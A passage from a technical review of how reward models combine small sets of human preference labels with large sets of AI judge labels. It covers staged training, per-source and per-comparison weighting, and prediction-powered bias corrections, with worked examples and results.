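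Only the HelpSteer2 column shows results for training on cheap labels first and human labels second, and its gains are the largest. The 72B model's score rose from 69.9% to 77.2% for recognizing correct mathematics solutions and from 60.8% to 69.3% on one of the coding tests. The gains shrink from left to right, which suggests that the forum stage matters less as the second dataset grows. But the three datasets also differ in topic and in who labeled them, so size may not be the only reason.

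A reward model is supposed to track what people like, not only recognize correct proofs. On votes from Chatbot Arena, adding the forum stage before HelpSteer2 raised the 72B model's accuracy from 64.8% to 66.7%, a modest gain for 15 million extra pairs. That was better than the 65.1% from 100,000 GPT-4 labels without a forum stage, but worse than the 68.1% from the 800,000 RLHFlow labels. The 7,000 human labels alone came within half a point of the 100,000 GPT-4 labels.

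The forum stage also made the models less likely to prefer a worse answer for its style. On OffsetBias, a test in which the worse answer is well written but wrong or off-topic, the 7B model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 scored 63.8% without the forum stage and 82.4% with it. After correcting for style, the scores were 78.9% and 86.6%. More than half of the uncorrected gain therefore came from relying less on length and formatting, which AI judges often overrate.

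The forum stage also improved the policies trained with the reward models. The team trained two reward models on its own preference data, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each to train a policy. On internal benchmarks, the policy from the reward model with the forum stage scored 64.5 in coding and 78.1 in creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 for the other policy. The team does not say who labeled its preference data.

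### Why more votes did not teach taste

Before any fine-tuning, *WorldPM* tracked how the loss on different test sets changed as the models saw more votes. On answers with hidden flaws, the loss fell steadily for all three model sizes. On questions with a correct answer, only the 72B model improved on every test set. On the three sets of subjective preferences (Chatbot Arena votes, the HelpSteer2 labels and a set labeled mainly by GPT-4), the loss leveled off early or even rose, whatever the model's size.

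The researchers attribute this partly to style. Early in training, the model agreed with the votes on 82% of pairs where the winning answer was longer but only 57% where it was shorter. The first figure then stayed roughly constant while the second rose, so the model was gradually relying less on length. If chatbot users and GPT-4 favor longer, more formatted answers, a model that relies less on style will score lower on their labels.

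This can't be the full explanation. Correcting for style made the 72B model look better than the 7B one on most subjective sets, but more votes still brought no improvement. On HelpSteer2, where annotators followed written guidelines, the correction changed almost nothing, yet the loss was just as flat. It seems more likely that Stack Exchange voters and chatbot users want somewhat different things. The researchers also suspect conflicts beyond length and formatting. If so, the votes are a biased measure of what chatbot users like, and more votes can't remove the bias.

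None of this is strong evidence about AI labels. Forum votes are heuristic labels, but people with expertise in the subject cast them in huge numbers. Their errors come from what a forum rewards, while a judge model has different biases, such as favoring markdown. Training on a judge's labels first might therefore increase a reward model's dependence on style, even where training on votes first reduces it.

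### A first stage without preferences

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed preferences from the first stage. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognize whether the same language model wrote two texts. The researchers took the beginning of a document and drew two models at random from a large pool. The first model wrote two continuations and the second wrote one. One of the first model's continuations served as a reference, and the reward model learned to score the first model's other continuation higher than the second model's. Nobody has to judge which text is better, because the labels only record which model wrote each one.

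After this stage, the reward model can measure how closely an answer resembles a reference, but not which similarities matter to people. It learns this in the second stage, for which company staff ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, the reward model compares the policy's answer with a reference written by a strong model such as GPT-4o.

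The researchers tested the value of each part by training the same 8-billion-parameter policy with different versions of the reward model and averaging its scores on 20 benchmarks. The policy averaged 56.5 before training.

| Reward model | 1.8B parameters | 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Without the first stage | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Without the first stage or reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |

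The first stage therefore added 2 to 3 points. This comparison is more informative than the paper's headline results against other reward models, because some of those results reflect the advantage of seeing a good answer. Oddly, the reward models without the first stage predicted human preferences nearly as well as full POLAR, and fell behind only when they were used to train a policy. A developer who checked only agreement with human labels might have concluded that the first stage wasn't worth its cost.

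Removing the human stage lowered preference accuracy. The smaller model picked the human-preferred answer 66.3% of the time after training on AI labels alone and 74.0% after both stages. The 66.3% is barely better than the 65.5% that Dou and colleagues got from an off-the-shelf measure of text similarity. The reward model therefore learned most of what it captured about human preferences from the human labels.

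POLAR saves labels but needs a lot of computing. For the 7B model, its first stage used 912 GPUs for 175 hours and its second used 16 GPUs for about half an hour, so the first took roughly 20,000 times as much computing. Its human set is also fairly large for this field, with 150,000 ranked examples, nearly four times as many as HelpSteer3-Preference. *GRAM* (2025) also trains in two stages, but its first task is different. Its reward model first learns to write pairs of answers to a prompt, which takes no preference labels, and then learns from labeled comparisons to choose between answers.

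### AI labels first

The clearest test so far of the order Lee and colleagues suggested comes from music. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for songs that AI systems generate from a description, lyrics or a reference recording. For the first stage of training, they had Qwen3-Omni, a model that can process audio, compare 130,000 pairs of clips, and kept the 110,000 that passed a consistency check. The second stage used 6,647 human-labeled examples, some comparisons and others ratings from 1 to 5. Human labels therefore made up just under 6% of the total.

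The researchers took precautions in both stages. In the first, they used label smoothing, which treats each AI label as slightly uncertain so that the model doesn't learn extreme scores from wrong labels. In the second, they stopped after 250 steps, which was fewer than two passes over the human data.

| Training | CMI-Pref, accuracy | Music Arena, accuracy | PAM, correlation | MusicEval, correlation |
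|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 71.1% | 64.3% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Human labels only | 72.2% | 71.3% | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| AI labels, then all human labels | 76.1% | 73.4% | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| AI labels, then MusicEval ratings only | 69.0% | 64.8% | 0.43 | 0.35 |

The first two columns measure how often the model picks the clip that people preferred, and the last two measure how well its scores follow human ratings. Training in both stages scored highest in all four columns. On Music Arena, the 2-point gain over training on human labels alone could be chance, because the test has only 1,340 comparisons, but the improvements in correlation are large. CMI-Pref left little room to improve, since three annotators who relabeled its test pairs agreed with the original labels about 75% of the time.

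The human stage also made the reward model agree much less with Qwen3-Omni, its AI labeler. Their agreement on judgments about musical quality fell from 80.6% after the AI stage to 63.7% after the human stage.

The last row of the table shows that fine-tuning on the MusicEval ratings alone made the model worse at predicting human preferences on CMI-Pref, and even worse on MusicEval's own test clips. Human labels are therefore not enough to make a second dataset useful.

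The gains will probably be smaller for text. Ma and colleagues kept the audio and text encoders frozen and started the rest of the network, about 30 million parameters, from random values. With human labels alone, the network had to learn all of those parameters from 6,647 examples. A reward model for text usually starts from a language model that can already distinguish many good answers from bad ones, so the AI labels have less to add.

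Two other projects use the first stage for somewhat different purposes. *MSRL* (2026) trains a generative reward model on plentiful text preferences, then on a small set of comparisons that involve images. The text stage added 6.9 points on a benchmark of such comparisons, and increasing the image set from 5,000 to 20,000 examples brought diminishing returns. *VA-Judger* (2026), a reward model for video with sound, starts with pairs in which one clip is obviously better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched human annotators on 80% of 200 trial pairs, writes the judgments for these. The later stages move to harder pairs and use rewards based on the reasons people gave. Using AI judgments for the easy pairs is sensible because a judge model's biases matter least when the difference in quality is large.

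These experiments show the effect of dropping a stage, but not of swapping their order. The formatting example suggests that order should matter, because the labels used last are the most likely to overwrite what the model learned from the others. *Rewarding Creativity* trains on the human labels first, so its reward model risks drifting back toward the AI judges' preferences. Testing this would require training three models on the same labels, one with the AI labels first, one with the human labels first and one with both mixed together, and comparing them on held-out human labels.

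## How should the two sources be weighted when trained together?

The simplest approach to pooled training is to count all human and AI labels equally, but if the AI labels far outnumber the human ones, the reward model learns nearly all of the judge model's biases. Counting each human label several times helps, but the best multiple differs from one feature of the answers to another. The most promising method uses a small trusted set to learn a separate weight for every comparison.

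### One weight for each source

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, studied how to combine a little good data with a lot of cheap data. Applied to n human labels and m AI labels, their loss is

$$L = \frac{1-\alpha}{n}\sum_{\text{human}} \ell_i \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{\text{AI}} \ell_j,$$

where ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison and α is the AI labels' share of the total weight. If every label counts equally, α is m/(n + m).

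With 5,000 human labels and 95,000 AI labels, counting every label equally makes α 0.95. In the earlier formatting example, people choose the formatted answer 57% of the time and the judge model chooses it 90% of the time. On pairs that differ only in formatting, the loss is lowest when the reward model predicts the weighted average of these rates, 88%, which means a score bonus of about 2.0 for formatting. The human labels have almost no effect on this bonus, which would be 2.2 with the AI labels alone and 0.28 if the reward model matched people.

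Suppose each human label now appears four times in the training set (a method called RLTHF also repeats its human labels). The human share of the weight rises from 5% to 17%, the prediction falls to 84%, and the bonus falls to 1.7. With 19 copies of each human label, the two sources would have equal weight, but the prediction would still be 73.5%.

A developer who cared only about formatting would throw the AI labels away. But a reward model has to learn about a great many features, and 5,000 human labels contain few examples of each. If one comparison in a hundred bears on formatting, the developer has 50 relevant human labels and 950 relevant AI labels. An estimate from 50 human labels is typically off by 7 percentage points through chance alone. In the simplest case that Jain and colleagues analyze, the expected squared error of the pooled estimate is

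$$\alpha^2\,(b^2 + v_{\text{AI}}) + (1-\alpha)^2\, v_{\text{human}},$$

where b is the bias of the AI labels and each v is the variance, or chance error, of one source. The table applies this formula to formatting, where the bias is 33 points, and to a milder case in which people favor some feature 57% of the time and the judge favors it 60% of the time.

| Weight on the AI labels | Typical error, formatting | Typical error, milder case |
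|---|---|---|
| 0% (human labels only) | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 50% (each human label 19 times) | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| 83% (each human label four times) | 27.3 | 3.1 |
| 95% (each human label once) | 31.4 | 3.2 |
| 100% (AI labels only) | 33.0 | 3.4 |

The best α is about 4% for formatting and 81% for the milder case. A single weight per source is a compromise between them, and the developer usually doesn't know which features the judge model gets badly wrong.

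In this model, training with the best α always beats using the human labels alone, however bad the AI labels are. The gain can be small, though: for formatting, the error only falls from 7.0 to 6.8 points. To find a good α, a developer can train with several values and compare the losses on held-out human labels. Jain and colleagues found that the α chosen this way performs close to the best one. They also fitted a formula that predicts the error of any mixture from a few training runs on each source separately, so a developer doesn't have to train a model for every candidate mixture.

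In one experiment, the researchers classified film reviews from IMDB with help from reviews on other sites. A well-chosen weight gave lower error than either source alone, while counting all reviews equally sometimes did worse as they added more outside reviews. They did not test preference labels, but combining AI and human labels involves the same tradeoff between bias and chance error.

### Weights can lose their effect

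In a single pass over the data, giving a human label a weight of four has roughly the same effect as including it four times. Repetition also makes the human labels easier for the network to memorize.

Weights also matter less the longer training goes on. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes over the data, most ratios gave results they could not distinguish from those of unweighted training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained this finding theoretically for networks large enough to fit every training label.

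Weights matter when labels conflict. If a human label and an AI label disagree about whether to raise or lower the reward for formatting, the label with the larger weight determines the direction. A network that has memorized both pairs can fit both labels, so the weights no longer decide between them. A developer who relies on weights should therefore stop training early or make only one pass through the data. Penalizing large parameters also restores some of the weights' effect, but the strength of the penalty then partly determines how large that effect is.

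### Correcting the AI labels instead

A developer can also change the labels or the loss instead of the weights. The smallest such change is to use the soft labels described earlier. If the judge model gives the chosen answer a probability s, the loss becomes −s log σ(Δ) − (1 − s) log σ(−Δ), where Δ is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the other. This works well if s matches the share of people who would choose that answer. If the judge gives formatted answers a probability of 0.9 but only 57% of people choose them, soft labels teach the same bias as hard ones.

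A developer can also make soft labels by training a model on the human labels and averaging its predictions with the AI labels. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) point out in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* that this requires a large set of trusted labels, because a model trained on too few may be less reliable than the noisy labels it is meant to improve.

Gold loss correction is a different method, proposed for classifying images and text. It first trains a classifier on the noisy labels. It then runs that classifier on the trusted examples and averages its predictions for each true class, which gives a table of error rates, such as how often the noisy labels call a cat a dog. Finally, it trains a new classifier, passing its predictions through this table before comparing them with the noisy labels. The new classifier can then predict the true class while the table accounts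 for the errors. On trusted examples, the method uses the ordinary loss.

For comparisons in random order, the table reduces to one error rate, e, and the corrected loss for an AI label is

$$-\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where Δ is the score of the answer the judge chose minus the score of the other.

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A and the judge model's error rate is 20%. The AI labels then favor A 74% of the time. Ordinary training on many such labels leads to a prediction of 74%, while the corrected loss is lowest at the true 90%. Label smoothing, which Ma and colleagues used in their music experiment, moves the prediction further from 90%. If the developer treats every AI label as 80% certain, the prediction drops to 64%.

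Hendrycks and colleagues tested the correction on IMDB reviews, with about 1,250 trusted labels, or 5% of the training set. The correction lowered the average error across eleven levels of corruption from 26.7% to 25.0% when they replaced labels with random ones, and from 49.2% to 25.2% when they reversed labels. The modest gain with random labels is the better guide to AI labels, because the reversal test went as far as flipping every label, and few judge models are wrong most of the time.

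The correction also assumes that the error rate is the same for every comparison, which formatting violates. With a uniform error rate of 20%, AI labels could favor an answer at most 80% of the time, but they favor the formatted answer 90% of the time. The corrected loss keeps falling as the formatting bonus grows without limit, so the correction makes the bias worse. Pan and colleagues raise a similar objection to noise corrections for reward models, since complex or ambiguous prompts produce more errors than simple ones. The statistical corrections in the next section instead estimate the net error and subtract it.

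### Learning a weight for each dataset

A developer with trusted labels can learn the weights instead of guessing them. In *DORM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter reward model on 50,000 examples from five public datasets and learned one weight per dataset. Their algorithm alternates between improving the reward model on the weighted data and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on 3,500 validation pairs.

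Each example's starting weight comes from running the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off. The weight is high if the scores vary a lot between runs, which suggests the model has something to learn from the example, and low if the scores contradict the label, which suggests the label may be wrong. A penalty then keeps the weights near these starting values.

Human data did not always end up with the higher weight. Of the two human-labeled datasets, HelpSteer2, which used trained annotators, rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while OpenAssistant2 fell from 0.13 to 0.07. The synthetic dataset Magpie rose from 0.22 to 0.31. Even OffsetBias, built to counteract the biases of judge models, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The weights reflect what helped on the validation pairs, and a different validation set could have reversed some of these changes.

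On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 90.2% with the learned weights. The unweighted baseline had the 3,500 validation pairs in its training data, so both models had access to the same labels. But the algorithm also uses the validation pairs to update the reward model directly, so the weights may not account for the whole gain.

### Learning a weight for each comparison

A weight per dataset still treats a judge model's good and bad labels alike. Driss and colleagues, whose Gemini labels supplied the 68% agreement rate discussed earlier, published a method in October 2026 that gives every comparison its own weight. It works as follows:

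1. Give all comparisons the same weight and train the reward model on the weighted Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Measure the model's loss on the target set, a small collection of trusted comparisons.
3. Calculate how the target loss would have changed if each weight had been slightly higher.
4. Raise the weights that would have lowered the target loss, lower the others, and repeat.

The third step requires a metagradient, a derivative that runs backward through the training process itself. For a single training step it is easy to write down. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on comparison i, and η the step size. Training changes the parameters from θ to θ′ = θ − η Σ $w_i g_i$, so the effect of the weight $w_i$ on the target loss L′ is

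$$\frac{\partial L'(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\,\eta\; g_i \cdot \nabla L'(\theta').$$

A comparison gains weight if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as the target set would. When the formatting bonus is too high, human labels in the target set push it down, so AI-labeled pairs gain weight if the plain answer won and lose weight if the formatted answer won. To bring the judge's 90% preference for formatted answers down to the human 57%, each label for a plain answer would have to count about 6.8 times as much as a label for a formatted one.

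The method is also limited because weights change how much a label counts, not which answer it favors. If the judge model in that example had chosen the formatted answer every time, no weights on its labels could have taught the reward model that people sometimes prefer the plain one.

Over a full training run the calculation is much harder, because a comparison seen early affects every later step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced an algorithm that computes exact metagradients for large models, and Driss and colleagues built on it. To save compute, Driss and colleagues usually divide each pass over the data into ten segments. After each segment they compute the metagradient for that segment alone, update the data weights, and continue from the current model. After each pass they restart from the original model but keep the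 data weights. They typically make five to ten passes.

Segmenting ignores a comparison's effect on later segments, but it captures much more than an older approach that looks only one step ahead. On 30,000 Arena votes, the new method reached a lower loss than the alternatives for the same amount of compute, provided it ran for at least four passes.

### From small models to large ones

The passes take a lot of compute. For a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters and 77,000 votes, the method needed 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss that no alternative using less compute had matched. Driss and colleagues therefore looked for a way to learn the weights once and reuse them.

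A learned rule can compute each comparison's weight from its text, which avoids storing a separate weight for every comparison. An embedding model turns the prompt and the two answers into 1,536 numbers each. The rule multiplies each of these 4,608 numbers by a learned coefficient, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a function that keeps the result positive. It has 4,609 parameters regardless of the dataset's size, and it can weight comparisons it wasn't trained on. On a pool of Arena votes and science questions, it did about as well as separate weights.

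They then froze the weights learned with the 0.5B model and trained reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the weighted data. Both kinds of weights improved on unweighted training at every size. The rule also helped when the researchers learned it on 45,000 votes and applied it to the full set of 155,000. *DataRater* (2025), an earlier project that learned to rate text for training language models, also found that its ratings carried over between model sizes.

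These tests of the rule used human votes and science questions. It is less clear whether a linear rule can find the bad labels in a large AI-labeled set, because its input does not include who labeled each pair. The rule can give less weight to topics where Gemini tends to be wrong, but it cannot distinguish a Gemini label from a human one on similar text.

### Mixing human and Gemini labels

Driss and colleagues trained 0.5B reward models on 45,000 Arena votes, on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, and on both together. The two sets covered different comparisons. They measured the loss on 547 held-out votes for sophisticated, specialized prompts.

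Without learned weights, training on the human votes alone gave the lowest loss, followed by the mixture and then the Gemini labels alone. Adding the 110,000 AI labels therefore didn't help. By the earlier calculation, these labels would have been worth about 14,400 human votes if their errors were purely random, so many of the errors are probably systematic.

With learned weights, the Gemini labels alone came much closer to the human votes, and the mixture did best. This is the most direct evidence that adding many AI labels to a smaller human set can help, as long as the weights are right.

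The count of human labels should include the target set, which held 3,000 expert votes, and the 100 trusted labels the researchers used to decide when to stop training. In the mixture, human labels made up 29% of the training pool and 30% of all labels used. Even the weighted run on Gemini labels relied on 3,100 human labels, or 2.7% of the total. The unweighted runs had the 100 labels but not the 3,000, so part of the gain from weighting may come from having more human information about the kind of prompt in the test.

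The experiment also measured loss, which falls when a reward model becomes less overconfident, even if it picks the same answers. Other results suggest that reduced overconfidence is unlikely to be the only benefit. In a separate test, the researchers chose weights to help the reward model reproduce Arena's ranking of language models. The median rank correlation on language models it had not seen rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and a change in confidence alone would not alter the ranking.

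The gains were large when the target set differed from the training data. The target set for mathematics, science and coding had 6,796 comparisons from qualified annotators or checks of mathematical correctness. A reward model trained on all 155,000 Arena votes had a test loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin flip. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557, which means the typical probability the model gave to the right answer rose from about 52% to 57%.

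Weighting also worked better than keeping only the comparisons that seemed most useful. On the same science test, under matched conditions, weighting had a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best of three selection methods. Selection can also introduce bias. When one of the methods kept the top tenth of the votes, the shorter answer had won in 81% of them, compared with 40% of all votes. The test loss rose to 1.74, far worse than guessing.

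The method can also identify bad data without information about its source. When the researchers mixed in 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or manipulators, the weights of those votes gradually fell, and the reward model recovered in almost every mixture. In some runs on expert prompts, though, the first few updates lowered the test loss and later ones only fitted quirks of the target set.

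Several of the researchers have commercial ties to this work. Anastasios Angelopoulos, a co-author, is co-founder and chief executive of LMArena (SiliconANGLE, 2026), now called Arena, which sells AI evaluations. Arena uses reward models trained on its votes to rank new language models, and says these reward models predict human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as Gemini 3 Flash. Andrew Ilyas, another co-author, is co-founder and chief scientist of Hiddenweights, which automates the design of training data and rewards. Hedi Driss and Yejin Huh also work there. Both companies benefit if human votes are valuable and learned weights work. The main training votes are public, so outsiders can repeat much of the research.

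### Should trusted labels guide the weights or train the model?

A developer with a few thousand trusted labels could also train on them. Driss and colleagues tested three ways of combining 33,000 Arena votes with up to 6,796 science comparisons. They trained on all the science comparisons, used them all as the target set, or used 250 as the target set and trained on the rest. The third method gave the lowest test loss at every amount of science data they tested, from a quarter of the comparisons to all of them.

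This means a developer can get good weights without giving up many training labels. With 6,796 trusted labels, 6,546 can still go into training. The paper presents the result as an improvement over fine-tuning, but it describes the science comparisons as going into "ordinary training", which may mean they were added to the pool rather than used in a second stage. That makes the result weaker evidence against the sequential training covered in the previous section.

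### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias behind

Driss and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning can fail to remove an error that reweighting removes. The proof concerns linear regression, in which a model multiplies each feature of an input by a coefficient and adds up the results. The true answer depends on only one feature. A cheap labeler gets half the examples exactly right and is off by δ on the other half, too high when a second, irrelevant feature is positive and too low when it is negative. The inputs also contain a vast number of weak, meaningless features.

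Training on all the AI labels gives the irrelevant feature a false coefficient of about 0.4δ, no matter how many labels there are. The developer then fine-tunes the model on n′ correct labels until it fits them perfectly. The model can do this partly by adjusting the meaningless features, which removes the errors on those n′ examples without fully correcting the false coefficient, so the bias remains on new examples.

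Reweighting instead uses the same n′ labels as a target set. It searches the cheap examples for a subset that produces a model with low loss on the target set. Because half of the cheap labels are right, the pool contains a subset with no errors, and as the pool grows, the chosen model's error falls to zero. The target set is too small to train a good model from scratch, but it is large enough for comparing models trained on different subsets.

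How much this matters depends on how easily the model can memorize. Roughly λ/(λ + n′) of the false coefficient survives fine-tuning, where λ is the combined variance of the meaningless features and n′ is the number of correct labels. If λ equals n′, half of the bias remains. If λ is 1 and n′ is 3,000, only about one part in 3,000 remains, which is too little to notice. The theorem holds in both cases, so it shows that fine-tuning can leave a serious bias, but not that it usually does.

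The proof also assumes that the search finds the best subset of examples. There are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose 40 examples from 100. The practical method adjusts its weights step by step, and the researchers say their theorems do not guarantee that it finds the best ones. In practice, developers would stop fine-tuning before the model fitted every label, which would make the comparison fairer to fine-tuning. Human labels also contain mistakes, which would make the search harder.

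The most important assumption for AI labels is that half of them are free of the bias. This is plausible when a judge model is wrong on certain topics and reliable on others. It is less plausible when a bias affects nearly every label, as a preference for markdown might, because the pool may then contain no large unbiased subset.

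## Can a few human labels remove the bias of many AI labels?

A few thousand human labels can remove a judge model's average bias from any number of AI labels, even if nobody knows what causes the bias. But the AI labels don't add much precision. For estimating an average, combining the human labels with any number of AI labels is usually less precise than doubling the number of human labels.

### Measure the error, then subtract it

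The judge model also labels the pairs that people have labeled. The developer measures how the model's labels differ from the human labels and subtracts that difference from the result on the large AI-labeled set.

Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 55% of the time and an AI judge prefers it 63% of the time. The developer has 5,000 human labels and 95,000 AI labels. Pooling them gives 0.05 × 55% + 0.95 × 63%, or 62.6%, so the human labels barely change the estimate. If the judge also labels the 5,000 pairs that people labeled, it chooses the longer answer about 3,150 times, while people chose it about 2,750 times, a difference of 8 points. Subtracting that difference from 63% gives the correct 55%.

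The developer could also have gotten the 55% estimate from the human labels alone. The AI labels are useful because they show whether the 5,000 pairs are typical. Suppose that by chance people chose the longer answer in 56% of those pairs. If the judge chose it in 63.7% of the same pairs, compared with 63% in the large set, the small set probably contains too many pairs in which the longer answer is really better. The corrected estimate is 63 − (63.7 − 56), or 55.3%, which is closer to the truth than 56%.

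Let z be 1 when a person prefers the longer answer and 0 otherwise, and let ẑ be the same for the judge. With n human-labeled pairs and N pairs that only the judge has labeled, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI}} \hat z_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human}} (\hat z_i - z_i).$$

The first term contains the judge's bias, and the second estimates that bias. Unlike the gold loss correction in the previous section, this method does not assume that the judge errs at the same rate on every pair.

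### An old idea from survey sampling

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1970s. They often have rough predictions for everyone in a population but accurate measurements for only a random sample. The difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, averages the predictions and then corrects that average by the mean prediction error in the sample.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the approach to machine learning. Its method produces valid confidence intervals from a small set of true labels and a large set of model predictions, with no assumptions about the model that made the predictions. For averages, *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the method's formula is identical to the difference estimator. Prediction-powered inference also extends the approach to any quantity that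 minimizes a convex loss. This includes the coefficients of a logistic regression, such as a Bradley–Terry model with fixed features.

*PPI++* (2023) added a setting, λ, for how much to rely on the AI labels:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar z_{\text{human}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat z}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{\hat z}_{\text{human}}\right).$$

Bars denote averages, and subscripts show which set of pairs is averaged. The estimate uses only human labels when λ = 0 and applies the full correction when λ = 1. The bracket is the difference between the judge's averages on two random samples from the same pool, so its expected value is zero and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Statisticians call such a term a control variate, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains.

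### What the correction costs

The full correction has the variance

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat z)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(\hat z - z)}{n}.$$

More AI labels shrink only the first term. The second depends on how often the judge and people disagree, since ẑ − z is zero whenever they agree. At 75% agreement, the variance of ẑ − z is 0.25 − 0.08² = 0.2436. With 5,000 human labels and 95,000 AI labels, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is then 0.72 percentage points. It is 0.70 with the human labels alone, so adding this judge's labels makes the estimate slightly worse. At 90% agreement, the standard error with both sets of labels falls to 0.46.

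| Estimate | Expected value | Standard error at 75% agreement | Standard error at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 55% | 0.70 points | 0.70 points |
| Plain pool | 62.6% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 55% | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Correction with the best λ | 55% | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The plain pool's estimate has by far the smallest standard error, but it is 7.6 points off. A developer who looked only at standard errors would trust it most.

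The best λ is 0.48 at 75% agreement and 0.79 at 90%. To see how much tuning can achieve, suppose AI labels are unlimited, so the judge's overall average is known exactly. The variance is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(z) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(z,\hat z) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(\hat z)\right].$$

The variance is smallest at λ = Cov(z, ẑ)/Var(ẑ), where it equals Var(z)(1 − ρ²)/n. Here ρ is the correlation between the human and AI labels. Combining the AI labels with n human labels therefore gives the same variance as using n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone.

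At 75% agreement, the judge and the person both choose the longer answer in 46.5% of pairs. If their choices were unrelated, this would happen in 0.55 × 0.63, or 34.65%, of pairs. The difference, 0.1185, is the covariance. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.49, so the human set is worth at most 1.3 times its size. At 90% agreement, the correlation is 0.81 and the human set is worth at most 2.8 times its size.

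With the correction, 5,000 human labels are therefore worth about 6,600 at 75% agreement. Under the earlier formula for random errors, 95,000 AI labels with the same agreement rate would be worth 23,750 human labels on nearly tied pairs. The correction gains much less from the same AI labels because it allows for the possibility that their errors are systematic.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* how many human labels this kind of correction can save when developers evaluate a language model. The goal is to estimate the model's true score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. A judge model marks every answer right or wrong, and a small random sample of the answers also has true marks.

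They first proved that no unbiased method can beat the tuned correction if it looks only at the marks and not at the content of the questions, so no such method can exceed the factor 1/(1 − ρ²). They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true marks at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of true marks needed by at most half.

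For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten correct ones, so it agrees with the true labels 90% of the time even though half of its rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between its labels and the true ones is 0.44, so each true label combined with the judge's labels is worth at most 1.8 true labels used alone. A judge that approved every answer would also agree 90% of the time, but its labels would add no information.

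In their experiments, the savings were often well below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the savings factor stayed below two except when the strongest judges judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks raised the factor on MMLU, to slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

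The same formula applies to preference labels. If each answer wins half the time, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one, so doubling the value of the human labels requires about 85.4% agreement. The 79–85% agreement that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench would multiply that value by 1.5 to just under 2, and Gemini 3 Flash's 68% agreement with Arena votes would multiply it by 1.15.

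Part of this ceiling comes from disagreement among people. If 89% of people favor the same answer in every pair, two people agree about 80% of the time. A judge that always picked the majority's answer would give a factor of only 2.5, because it can't predict which people will disagree with the majority.

### From an average to a reward model

To train a reward model, the developer applies the same correction to the loss:

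$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI}} \ell(\hat z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human}} \big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big],$$

where ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss under the given label. If the judge and the person agree on a pair, the bracket is zero. If they disagree, it simplifies. Let Δ be the score of the judge's choice minus the score of the person's choice. Then

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta) = -\Delta,$$

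so each disagreement adds Δ/n to the loss. Training lowers the score of the answer the judge chose and raises the score of the answer the person chose.

At 75% agreement, the judge and the person disagree on 1,250 of the 5,000 human-labeled pairs. The judge chose the longer answer in 825 of these and the person did in 425. The correction's net push against length therefore comes from 400 pairs, or 8% of the set, which is exactly how much more often the judge chose the longer answer than people did. A reward model would learn a length bonus of 0.53 from the AI labels alone and 0.52 from the AI and human labels pooled without correction. With the corrected loss, it would learn a bonus of 0.20, which matches people's own.

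This loss can keep falling because Δ has no lower bound, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss flattens out as the gap between two answers' scores grows. A large network can therefore keep lowering this loss by memorizing the 1,250 disagreements, without learning anything general. Stopping training early or limiting the size of the scores should help.

### A test on language models

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied the correction to DPO, which trains the policy on preference labels directly. They published the work in February 2026 and revised it in December. Their method, debiased DPO (DB-DPO), replaces ℓ with the DPO loss and gives each human-labeled pair a weight:

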